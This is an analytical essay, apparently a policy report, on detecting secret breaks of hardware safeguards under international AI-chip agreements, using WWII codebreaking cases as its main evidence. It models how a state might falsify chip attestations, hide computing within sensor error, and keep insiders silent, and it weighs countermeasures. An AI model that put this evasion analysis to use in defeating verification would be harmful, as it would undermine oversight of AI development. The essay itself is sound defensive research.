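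Hinsley says the Germans "never really did tumble to the idea that [Enigma] was unsafe". Meyer disagrees, arguing that from 1943 they acted as if they knew the Allies were attacking Enigma with machines on a large scale, despite what their experts said after the war. The German air force's chief signals officer had already banned sending operational orders by radio, and the army worried that cipher clerks were deliberately choosing settings the Allies could exploit.

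These accounts are compatible, because German officials suspected a break strongly enough to change their habits, but no institution was certain enough to replace the machine. According to Times Higher Education, the wartime code makers did not accept that the Allies had broken Enigma until Britain announced it in 1974. A verifying state that had doubts about its rival's chips might likewise ask for more frequent reports or new keys but continue to trust the safeguard.

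### The American attaché in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US military attaché in Cairo, sent Washington long radio reports on what the British told him about their forces and plans. In autumn 1941, an Italian intelligence unit opened the safe in the American embassy in Rome, photographed the codebook he used and put it back exactly where it was. By January 1942, Italy had shared the code with Germany. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* uses archives from both sides to reconstruct what happened next.

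Britain's first clue to the leak was an Enigma message of 24 April 1942, in which the German air force cited a "particularly reliable source" on British plans for an offensive. Margaret Storey, a Bletchley analyst who searched enemy messages for signs of leaks, first thought the source was probably an agent inside British headquarters. But on 10 June Bletchley deciphered a message in which the source called British training "inferior according to American ideas", which suggested an American traitor or a broken American code.

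The US Army's chief cryptologist, William Friedman, replied that the code was no longer in use, so the leak was probably the work of enemy agents. But Fellers was still using it. When British commandos attacked nine German airfields on the night of 12 June, they found the defenders expecting them. Fellers had reported the plan to Washington, and Bletchley had deciphered the German version of his report too late to warn the commandos.

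By 16 June Washington had confirmed that the code was compromised. The next day it wrote an order for Fellers to change codes, but the commercial telegraph company failed to send it for about a week. The leak ended on 24 or 25 June, some seven to nine months after the burglary and about six months after Germany received the code. The British took 53 days to get from the first clue to confirmation, and the Americans took another eight or nine to end the leak.

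Flicke, a German codebreaker, gives a different ending in *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*. He blamed a German radio play that dramatised the attaché's reports on 27 June. The CIA editors who published his account warned that he habitually exaggerated. They also quoted Italy's wartime intelligence chief, who noticed the reports becoming less useful from 25 June, two days before the play. New Lines Magazine's version fits the dates better. It also explains why Italy's army chief knew of an American plan to send an armoured division to Egypt but not that it had been cancelled. The plan went out in the old code, and the cancellation in the new one.

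The British found the leak because the Germans repeated Fellers' reports in a cipher that Britain could read, whereas an inspection of his codebook would have revealed nothing.

### Naval Cypher No. 3

Naval Cypher No. 3, which came into force in June 1941, was the main system that the British and American navies used to coordinate Atlantic convoys. Clerks first replaced words with four-figure numbers from a codebook, then disguised each number by subtracting another from a long table. This method is weak when two messages use the same part of the table. If the table's number is k and the two codebook numbers are a and b, the enemy sees a − k and b − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k and leaves a − b, so the enemy can look for pairs of common codebook numbers with that difference.

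The more messages the navies sent, the more often those messages used overlapping stretches of the table. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter in a US Navy history, says the Germans could usually read part of a message once three messages had used the same stretch, and sometimes after only two.

The German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, read Cipher No. 3 throughout 1942 and were reading 80% of its messages that December, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. On 15 December the British began to disguise the numbers that showed where in the cipher's table a message started, which stopped the Germans from reading the messages until February 1943. The Germans could then read the cipher again until a new one replaced it on 10 June. The break had lasted at least 17 months, including the gap of about two months.

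The Americans began to suspect that the Germans were reading convoy messages when they saw how well the U-boats anticipated convoys. On 18 February 1943, for instance, the German command rearranged its patrol lines within half an hour of a convoy being ordered to change course, and caught the convoy. US Navy codebreakers reported their suspicions eight days later but could not prove them, because the Germans might have learned of a convoy from agents, aircraft or prisoners.

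The proof came in May from three U-boat messages that the Germans had enciphered twice. In one, the German command gave an expected convoy's position for the evening of 6 May. Once the American codebreakers got access to the navy's convoy files, they found an Allied message giving the convoy's position at the same moment. The two positions were less than two nautical miles apart, and the German one was the middle of a square on the German naval map. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another chapter of the history, counts at least 39 suspected or confirmed cases from January to June 1943. By the end, the German command was passing decrypted information to its U-boats with little caution, but the U-boats were losing too heavily to make much use of it.

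The B-Dienst's reports carried a warning that recipients should pass them on only in urgent cases and in altered form, but copies went to commanders and attachés from Norway to the Aegean, as the Naval Historical Society of Australia also reports.

Proof took months partly because Allied codebreakers had not been receiving the orders that changed convoys' routes, and apparently nobody had a complete file of what the two navies had sent. The Americans were also reluctant to start an expensive change of cipher until they were certain. The Independent quotes a view that blames Britain's delays in changing its codes on logistics, poor organisation and divided responsibility. On this view, new codes were "just a printing job", and cheap compared with a ship.

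The Allies also had reasons to distrust No. 3 apart from the German messages they read. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945) says that British and American experts had worried about it since the United States entered the war, because it carried too much traffic. They replaced its tables increasingly often, and by February 1943 were doing so every ten days. By April they assumed that the enemy had recovered many of the codebook's numbers, and the British had already planned to introduce Naval Cypher No. 5 on 1 June. The decrypts gave the Allies proof and probably hurried the final change, but they would have replaced No. 3 before long anyway.

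### How far the pattern holds

These cases suggest that victims find out about a break through intelligence on the codebreaker more than by inspecting their own system.

| Break | How long it lasted | What alerted the victim | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish reading of Enigma | Several years before the war | Captured decrypts and prisoners | Changed procedures, kept the machine |
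| British and American reading of Enigma | Spring 1940 to 1945, with gaps | Losses at sea, an agent's warning | Added complications, kept the machine |
| Axis reading of Fellers' reports | Autumn 1941 to late June 1942 | Decrypts of German messages | Changed the code |
| German reading of Naval Cypher No. 3 | At least January 1942 to June 1943, with a gap | Decrypts, and worry about overuse | Replaced the cipher |
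| German reading of Naval Cypher No. 5 | Proved in October and November 1943 | Decrypts of U-boat messages | Introduced a more secure system by the end of the year |

Meyer adds that the British Army changed all its systems after capturing a German radio-intelligence company in North Africa in 1942. He concludes that governments generally adopt a completely new cipher only after a shock.

The pattern holds quite well for proof, but less well for suspicion and repair. The Admiralty's experts identified the main weakness of No. 3 by counting messages. In 1944 a young German naval officer, Lieutenant Frowein, studied Enigma for a few months and showed that someone who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The German navy decorated him and ordered new wheels, but too late to matter. His result suggests that earlier inspections had failed because the inspectors assumed from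 the start that the attack was impractical.

Routine cipher improvements also ended or interrupted breaks that nobody had proved. An NSA history says that German success against Britain's main naval systems peaked in 1940 and 1942, and that each decline followed an improvement in British ciphers.

The successful discoveries all depended on unusual access. Britain and the United States learned that Germany was reading Allied messages by reading German ones. Germany had no similar access to Bletchley's work, and even a correct report from a well-placed agent did not persuade it that its own messages were being read. These cases are very few and mostly come from one war, so they show how discovery can happen but not how often.

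### From ciphers to chips

War gave victims many chances to suspect that their codes had been broken. Acting on a decrypt often produced a visible event, such as a lost ship or a failed raid, and armies captured one another's documents and specialists. A state secretly training an AI model in peacetime might produce no visible event for months. But its engineers may feel less bound to secrecy than people who believed a leak would get someone killed, and they would have to keep quiet for as long as the agreement lasted.

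Codebreaking is also passive, so inspecting a German Enigma machine could not have revealed that the British were reading its messages. A chip break makes a device send false messages, and may leave altered code or hardware behind. Inspection should therefore work better for chips than it did for Enigma, provided the verifying state can get access to the chips.

The closest wartime parallel to falsified reports is Britain's use of captured spies. Because Britain read the Enigma messages of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, it knew when agents were due to arrive and caught them. It then used some of them to send the Abwehr false reports, and checked the Abwehr's messages to see whether the Germans believed the reports. Before the 1943 landings in Sicily, the British also let a body carrying forged letters drift ashore in Spain. Two weeks later they read a German order to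 reinforce two places in Greece that the letters had named as targets. A state sending false attestations would be attempting a similar deception, but probably without decrypts to show whether it was working.

Germany could not send inspectors to Bletchley Park, and Britain could not send them to the B-Dienst, so wartime victims had to rely on their own losses and whatever their spies and codebreakers could find. Under a chip agreement, the verifying state might have the right to enter the data centre, take away a chip and question the staff. No wartime victim had that opportunity, so these cases provide little evidence of how well it would work.

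## How often a break would be discovered, and what would raise the rate

Neither wartime ciphers nor secret hardware tools give a yearly rate of discovery, so an estimate for chip safeguards has to start from software. If a secret has the same chance r of coming out each year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is (1 − r)^t, so the chance that it comes out within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t.

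RAND's records of secret exploits support two values of r. At 5.7% a year, 25% of breaks would be discovered within five years and 44% within ten. At 13.5% a year, which matches an average exploit life of 6.9 years, about 52% would be discovered within five years and 77% within ten. Both cases are illustrations based on software from before AI was used to search for flaws, and they leave out discoveries through spies and informers.

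The IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). A chip agreement would need a yearly discovery rate of 37% to reach the same chance within five years, or 21% to reach it within ten.

### Five routes to discovery

Someone else may find the same flaw, whether or not the state is using its break. That discovery would expose only the flaw, not the state's break, and a finder who works for a rival intelligence service may keep it secret.

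An insider may reveal a break. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimated this risk from three real scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people, exposed after six years), the Tuskegee syphilis experiment (up to 6,700 people, 25 years) and flawed forensic work at the FBI (up to 500 people, six years). The yearly risk that any one insider would expose the secret was about 4 in a million for the first two and 245 in a million for the third. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the formulas for secrets whose number of insiders changes, but the estimates stand. They are consistent with assuming that each scandal had an even chance of being exposed by the time it was.

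For a team of 500, these rates give a yearly risk of 0.2% to 11%. A team of 500 is realistic for a training project, since Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The one-in-a-thousand risk per person used earlier for illustration is about four times the highest of the three estimates.

The estimates could be too high because all three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out conspiracies that stayed secret. They could also be too low because the method divides the risk of exposure among everyone who might have been involved. If far fewer people understood the secret, each of them was more likely to reveal it than estimated.

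The verifying state may also learn of the break by spying on the service that found it, which is how the Allies proved that Germany was reading their convoy cipher. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect agencies to watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour and to try to penetrate its intelligence services. There are also few hardware security researchers to watch. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious ones. If several of the best in one country stopped publishing, a rival could notice. There is no public data on how often this kind of spying succeeds.

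A state that uses its break may reveal it through carelessness. It might release a model too capable to have been trained with the computing power it declared, or submit two reports that contradict each other. Even a careful state may be unable to make its reports match everything else the verifying state can measure, such as electricity use, heat and network traffic.

The table combines the five routes to discovery for a break that 20 people hold in reserve and for one that 500 people use constantly. The leak figures use the highest of the three scandal rates. The other figures are guesses, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

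| Route | Held in reserve | In constant use |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery of the flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Leak or defection | 0.5% | 11% |
| Intelligence on the service | 1% | 3% |
| Careless use | 0% | 3% |
| Mismatch with other evidence | 0% | 5% |
| All routes together | 6% | 24% |

The total yearly chance of discovery is slightly less than the sum of the chances for each route, because two routes can expose the same break in the same year. Multiplying the chances that a break survives each route gives the chance that it stays hidden for the year. For a break in constant use, this is 0.95 × 0.89 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 0.76, which leaves a 24% chance of discovery. Over ten years, the chance of discovery is 94% for the break in constant use and 48% for the one in reserve. Using the lowest leak rate instead of the highest reduces the yearly chance for constant use from 24% to 15%.

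Even if the yearly chance of discovery is high, discovery may come too late. A state that waits for a crisis and then runs all 100,000 chips for 29 days faces the higher rate for only a month. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of discovery during the run is about 2%. To stop such a state, the verifying state needs checks that can discover the break within days.

### When the routes depend on one another

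Multiplying the chances is correct only if the routes are independent. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the ideal case of two fully independent checks. A state with a 20% chance of fooling one and a 5% chance of fooling the other has a 1% chance of fooling both. But if every state that can fool the harder check can also fool the easier one, the chance is 5%. This could happen if the chips' reports and the power readings passed through the same server, because whoever controlled the server could alter both.

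The character of the state is another common cause. A disciplined service will keep its team small, its records consistent and its own messages secure, while a sloppy one may fail at all three. If half of all breaks belonged to disciplined services with a yearly discovery rate of 4%, and half to sloppy ones with a rate of 44%, the average rate would be 24%. After ten years, rivals would have discovered about 67% of the breaks, compared with 94% if every break had the average rate. Nearly all the breaks still hidden would belong to the disciplined services, which are probably the ones a verifying state should worry about most.

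Dependence between sources of evidence can also speed up discovery. A defector who knows that the reports are false, but not how, can tell engineers which chips to take apart. An odd power reading that would mean nothing by itself may become convincing when combined with an informer's account. A verifying state benefits only if the people who hold the separate clues compare them, which German and Allied officials often failed to do.

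### What silence proves

Suppose 200 states have signed chip agreements, 100 of them have a working break, and the verifying states have a 25% chance of discovering each break. On average, they will find 25 breaks and miss 75. Of the 175 states where they found no break, 75 (43%) have one. Finding no break in a given state therefore lowers the probability that it has one only from 50% to 43%.

If the chance of discovery is 80%, the share of states with clean records that are hiding a break falls to 17% (20 of 120). Better checks therefore make an honest state's clean record more convincing, which gives that state its own reason to accept them.

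Outsiders can conclude even less from silence. If the verifying states find a quarter of the breaks but announce only one discovery in five, the public hears of 5 breaks out of 100. Hearing nothing about a particular state then lowers the probability that it has broken the safeguards only from 50% to 49%.

Counting the known breaks has the same weakness. If each break had a 25% chance of discovery and three are known, the best guess is that there were about 12. The correction should be larger for recent chips, whose breaks have had less time to be discovered. A count of zero cannot be scaled up this way, but it is only weak evidence that there were no breaks, since at the same 25% chance of discovery, five secret breaks would have a 24% chance of all staying hidden.

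Whether insiders reveal a break also depends on what they would lose or gain by doing so. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if an insider would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. If such a conspiracy is supposed to have existed for years and nobody has defected, that is a good reason to doubt it. The absence of defectors is much weaker evidence when they would face prison or fear for their families. An engineer in a secret state programme normally faces such risks, so a verifying state should not be reassured by a lack of informers unless it has made informing safer and more rewarding.

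### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which is meant to be able to check compliance by itself:

1. Security features built into the AI chips.
2. Network taps, which sample the data passing between chips.
3. Analog sensors, which measure such things as power use and temperature.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff, who may struggle to lie consistently.
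6. National intelligence.

They call the layers largely independent. A state that breaks the first still has to evade the other five, and some of those could detect the break itself, since the people who find a hardware flaw or tamper with chips can also talk. The last three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

National intelligence already plays this role in nuclear verification, where the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments rather than from its own inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also leaves spying to member states. It argues that governments would have strong reasons to spy anyway, and that giving an international body the power to do so would be unprecedented.

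### Sensors and network taps

When a training run is spread over thousands of chips, they exchange data constantly, in a pattern that depends on the job. A network tap records a random sample of this traffic, which can be compared with the declared work. Analog sensors provide a cruder check by estimating how much computing took place. If the state claims to be forecasting the weather while training a model, the forecasts will seem to take too long or use too much electricity.

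The verifying state can also rerun random pieces of the declared work on chips it controls. If a tenth of the pieces are fake, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one fake. But a state might construct pieces that pass the test without having done the work, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

Measurement error limits what the sensors can detect. If they can account for computing only to within 10%, the state with 100,000 chips could hide its use of 10,000 of them and finish the forbidden run in about 290 days. With a 2% margin, it could hide only 2,000, and the run would take four years. By then the model might no longer be worth the risk, so better sensors can weaken the motive to cheat even if they never detect any cheating.

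*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also uses network and processor data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but on computers whose owners were not trying to fool it. If such software checked one job a day and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate jobs, an honest state would face about 18 false alarms a year. The verifying state would need a second kind of evidence before it acted on an alarm.

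The checked state, by contrast, worries that the devices will spy on it. Harack and colleagues note that reading a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak data even when the chip encrypts its work. They expect averages over longer periods to be safe, and suggest processing the finer readings only inside a system that both sides have inspected. Inspectors could read the sensors on site, so the devices would need no outside connection.

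Taps and sensors also have flaws, and researchers have broken dedicated security devices before. But makers can design taps and sensors for security alone and fit them to existing chips. If each sensor has its own key, a cheating state has to defeat several unrelated devices and make their readings agree. The strongest network taps would be harder to add, because chip makers often build the fastest connections into the same package as the chip. Precise checks might also need millions of devices, one for every chip.

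Closer scrutiny of declared chips may push a state towards hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced, and estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the state in the example declared. According to the same study, a secret site with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would be difficult to hide, but nobody could rule one out. Sensors at declared sites would not detect it, whereas informers and spies can expose both hidden chips and broken safeguards on declared ones.

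### Paying and protecting informers

Under the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues outline, employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifying state. They go in person because their government could watch or block their phones and computers. Every visit lasts the same time, so its length doesn't reveal who talked. Employees can also compare the official declaration with what they know. For example, someone who has never heard of a break may still know that the chips never ran the weather forecasts listed in the declaration.

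Paying insiders who report breaks could raise the rate of discovery. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million, a fifth of the settlement. Rewards may tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. Other insiders may report without payment because they are frightened of what their own project is building.

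If such a programme raised the risk per person to ten times the highest scandal rate, a team of 500 would have a 71% chance of exposure each year, and a team of 20 would have a 5% chance. The programme would therefore be far more likely to expose a break in use than one held in reserve.

Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes would work at all against a secret government project. The state running the project can keep the secret from everyone on the visiting list, choose loyal people for the work, and threaten the relatives of anyone who might talk. The verifying state cannot prove that the other state made no such threats. They conclude that whistleblower programmes suit open research better than military work.

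This is a strong objection, and secure offices and rewards only partly answer it. But the state's precautions also limit what it can do. If it trusts only 20 people, it may be able to find a flaw but not to run a training project and falsify millions of records. Baker and colleagues point out that this limit may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a cheating state will need fewer people. They mention requiring AI systems that do engineering to refuse such work and report it. The state could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it could reveal the cheating.

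*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project and see who accepts. Stings could also catch chip owners willing to rent chips to such a project. A foreign intelligence service would find stings difficult and provocative to run inside a rival's territory, but rumours of a few might make engineers suspicious of genuine recruiters.

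### Open designs, outside testing and bounties

Publishing a safeguard's design lets many more people look for its flaws. An interviewee told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their makers are more willing to change them. Aarne and Petrie recommend publishing the design of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a proposal to put a security processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. They also recommend giving researchers randomly chosen devices to attack.

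An open design also helps attackers. Aarne and Petrie reply that the main attackers would be the member states, which would know the design anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep out independent reviewers. This argument is convincing for the device's design, but less so for the choice of which chips to inspect or which work to rerun. The verifying state should keep those choices secret until the last moment.

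Rival blocs could also each build a security processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. A state that had planted a flaw in its own processor would still have to defeat its rival's. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. However, a mistake in the shared specification would appear in both processors.

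Testing a random sample of finished devices guards against tampering in the factory. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a state has altered 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 100 altered devices, the chance is about 10%. Sampling works only when the break leaves a trace in the device. Inspectors would find nothing if the state had copied a key or was exploiting a mistake present in every genuine chip.

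Ansari argues that chips do not need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, since even a rich state could not dissect and rewire thousands of chips one by one. Some physical attacks are much cheaper. DDRop's parts cost $159 per machine, so the parts for 100,000 chips would cost about $2 million, assuming eight AI chips per machine. But an inspector could find those parts in the 12,500 servers, so the low cost of the attack makes inspection more important.

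Harack and colleagues propose large bounties for flaws in the published designs, paid only to the first person to report each flaw, to encourage finders to report quickly. They would increase the bounties as the designs matured. If bounties raised the yearly rate of rediscovery from 5% to 15%, the chance of rediscovery within ten years would rise from 40% to 80%.

A bounty can work if it attracts enough honest researchers that one of them finds the same flaw the state found. This holds even though a state can always offer more than a manufacturer and an intelligence service will not sell its break for a prize. Even a $10 million bounty would be a third of one percent of the $3 billion that the 100,000 chips cost. The payer would need to guard against insiders who plant a flaw and have a friend collect the reward.

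### AI search by the verifying state

The verifying state could search for flaws itself, using AI and the manufacturer's design files. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported two new attacks on cryptography that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected a system in use, but attestations depend on digital signatures, so a similar attack on a chip's signature scheme could let a state forge attestations.

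AI may produce more claims than people can check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that how hard a claim is to check depends on the kind of attack. With a complete attack like the one on HAWK, anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A small speed-up like the one on AES is harder to confirm, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to check that it proves the right statement. Most useful chip breaks would be easy to confirm, because a tester could see whether the chip sends a valid report of work it did not do.

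The checked state can run the same search, and it owns the chips. The verifying state's best response is to search before the agreement starts and refuse to rely on the chips until the manufacturer has repaired any flaws it finds. It then has to repeat the search as AI improves, because each improvement gives both sides a new chance to find flaws the last search missed. Searching will do little for the agreement if the verifying state's own spies ask to keep those flaws unrepaired.

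AI could also look for cheating directly. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors that examine a data centre's records and design new tests as they go. The operator could wipe an auditor's memory afterwards to protect trade secrets, which a human inspector would remember. The auditor would need secure computers of its own, because a state that can falsify a chip's reports might falsify the auditor's too.

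### Replacing the security part

The verifying state may hesitate to look for flaws in the AI chip itself, because fixing one could mean replacing every chip. A flaw in a separate security part would be easier to act on. If the part costs 5% as much as a $30,000 chip, replacing it in 100,000 machines would cost $150 million, compared with $3 billion to replace the chips.

Regular replacement can also end a break that nobody has discovered. In the earlier calculation, constant hidden use with a stealth of 0.95 was worth 6.9 years' gain. If the two states install a redesigned part every year, and each redesign has a 50% chance of defeating the break, the value falls to 1.7 years' gain. The yearly discovery rate stays the same, but a state has much less reason to invest in a break or to save one for a crisis.

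The new part may have new flaws, and a known replacement date gives the state a reason to use its break before then. The two states could reduce the second problem by replacing a random share of the parts each month. The break would then stop working on some machines before others, and the false reports might start to contradict each other. A separate part also has to control everything that enters and leaves the chip, or the operator can bypass it.

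None of this hardware is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. China may become less dependent on foreign chip factories in that time, which would make it harder to get a common security part into everyone's chips.

### Comparing stockpiles without revealing them

While the measures so far are meant to catch a state that hides a flaw, *ExTRUST* is meant to remove the reason to hide a flaw that a rival already knows. Its designers assume that a state will be more willing to disclose an exploit once it learns that it is not the only owner.

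Each state describes every flaw in a standard form that lists the product, the type of weakness and the faulty function in the code. A computer turns each description into a fingerprint, so two states with the same flaw should get the same fingerprint. In the first prototype, the states stored the fingerprints in a shared blockchain. This was insecure because a state could guess likely descriptions, compute their fingerprints and look for matches in its own copy of the blockchain without anyone noticing.

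The final version uses multi-party computation, a method by which several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its input secret. It works as follows:

1. The states agree on a number of entries, such as 500. A state with fewer flaws fills the gaps with random numbers, which hides the size of its stockpile.
2. For each entry, the state supplies two secret codes. One will mean "only you have this" and the other "somebody else has it too".
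3. The states' computers jointly compare all the entries, without any computer seeing another state's list.
4. The system publishes one of the two codes for each entry. Everyone can see the code, but only the state that supplied it knows what it means and which flaw it refers to.

The designers tested the system's speed on five servers with simulated long-distance delays. A comparison among five states with up to 500 entries each took about 31 minutes. For the same number of entries, they give times of 4 minutes for two states and more than five hours for 15. The test used a random calculation of the same size rather than a comparison of real exploits, so it shows that the method is fast enough for diplomacy but not that two teams of experts would describe the same flaw in the same words. If their descriptions differed, the system would miss the match. The designers accept some missed matches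 because false ones would quickly destroy the states' trust.

The cryptography protects the calculation from cheating, but it cannot make a state enter every flaw in its stockpile. A state that is using a break to falsify its reports could leave that break out. A state could also enter a flaw it only suspects, and a match would reveal that someone else has found it. The system does not force anyone to disclose a flaw after a match.

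A further difficulty arises with only two members, because a match would tell each state that the other knew the flaw. In a group of five, a match does not show which of the other four knows it. If the checked state entered its break and got a match, it would learn that the verifying state knew the flaw and might already distrust its reports. A cheating state would value that information, so it might enter the break after all. But the verifying state would also learn from the match that the checked state knew the flaw, and could send inspectors the next day.

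ExTRUST would probably work best for flaws that both states keep for spying but would like repaired. Repairing them would still help a chip agreement, since some could also be used to falsify reports. A flaw in a chip's circuits may not fit the standard description, though, because it has no faulty function to name. The two states would have to agree on another way to describe such flaws without revealing what they had found.
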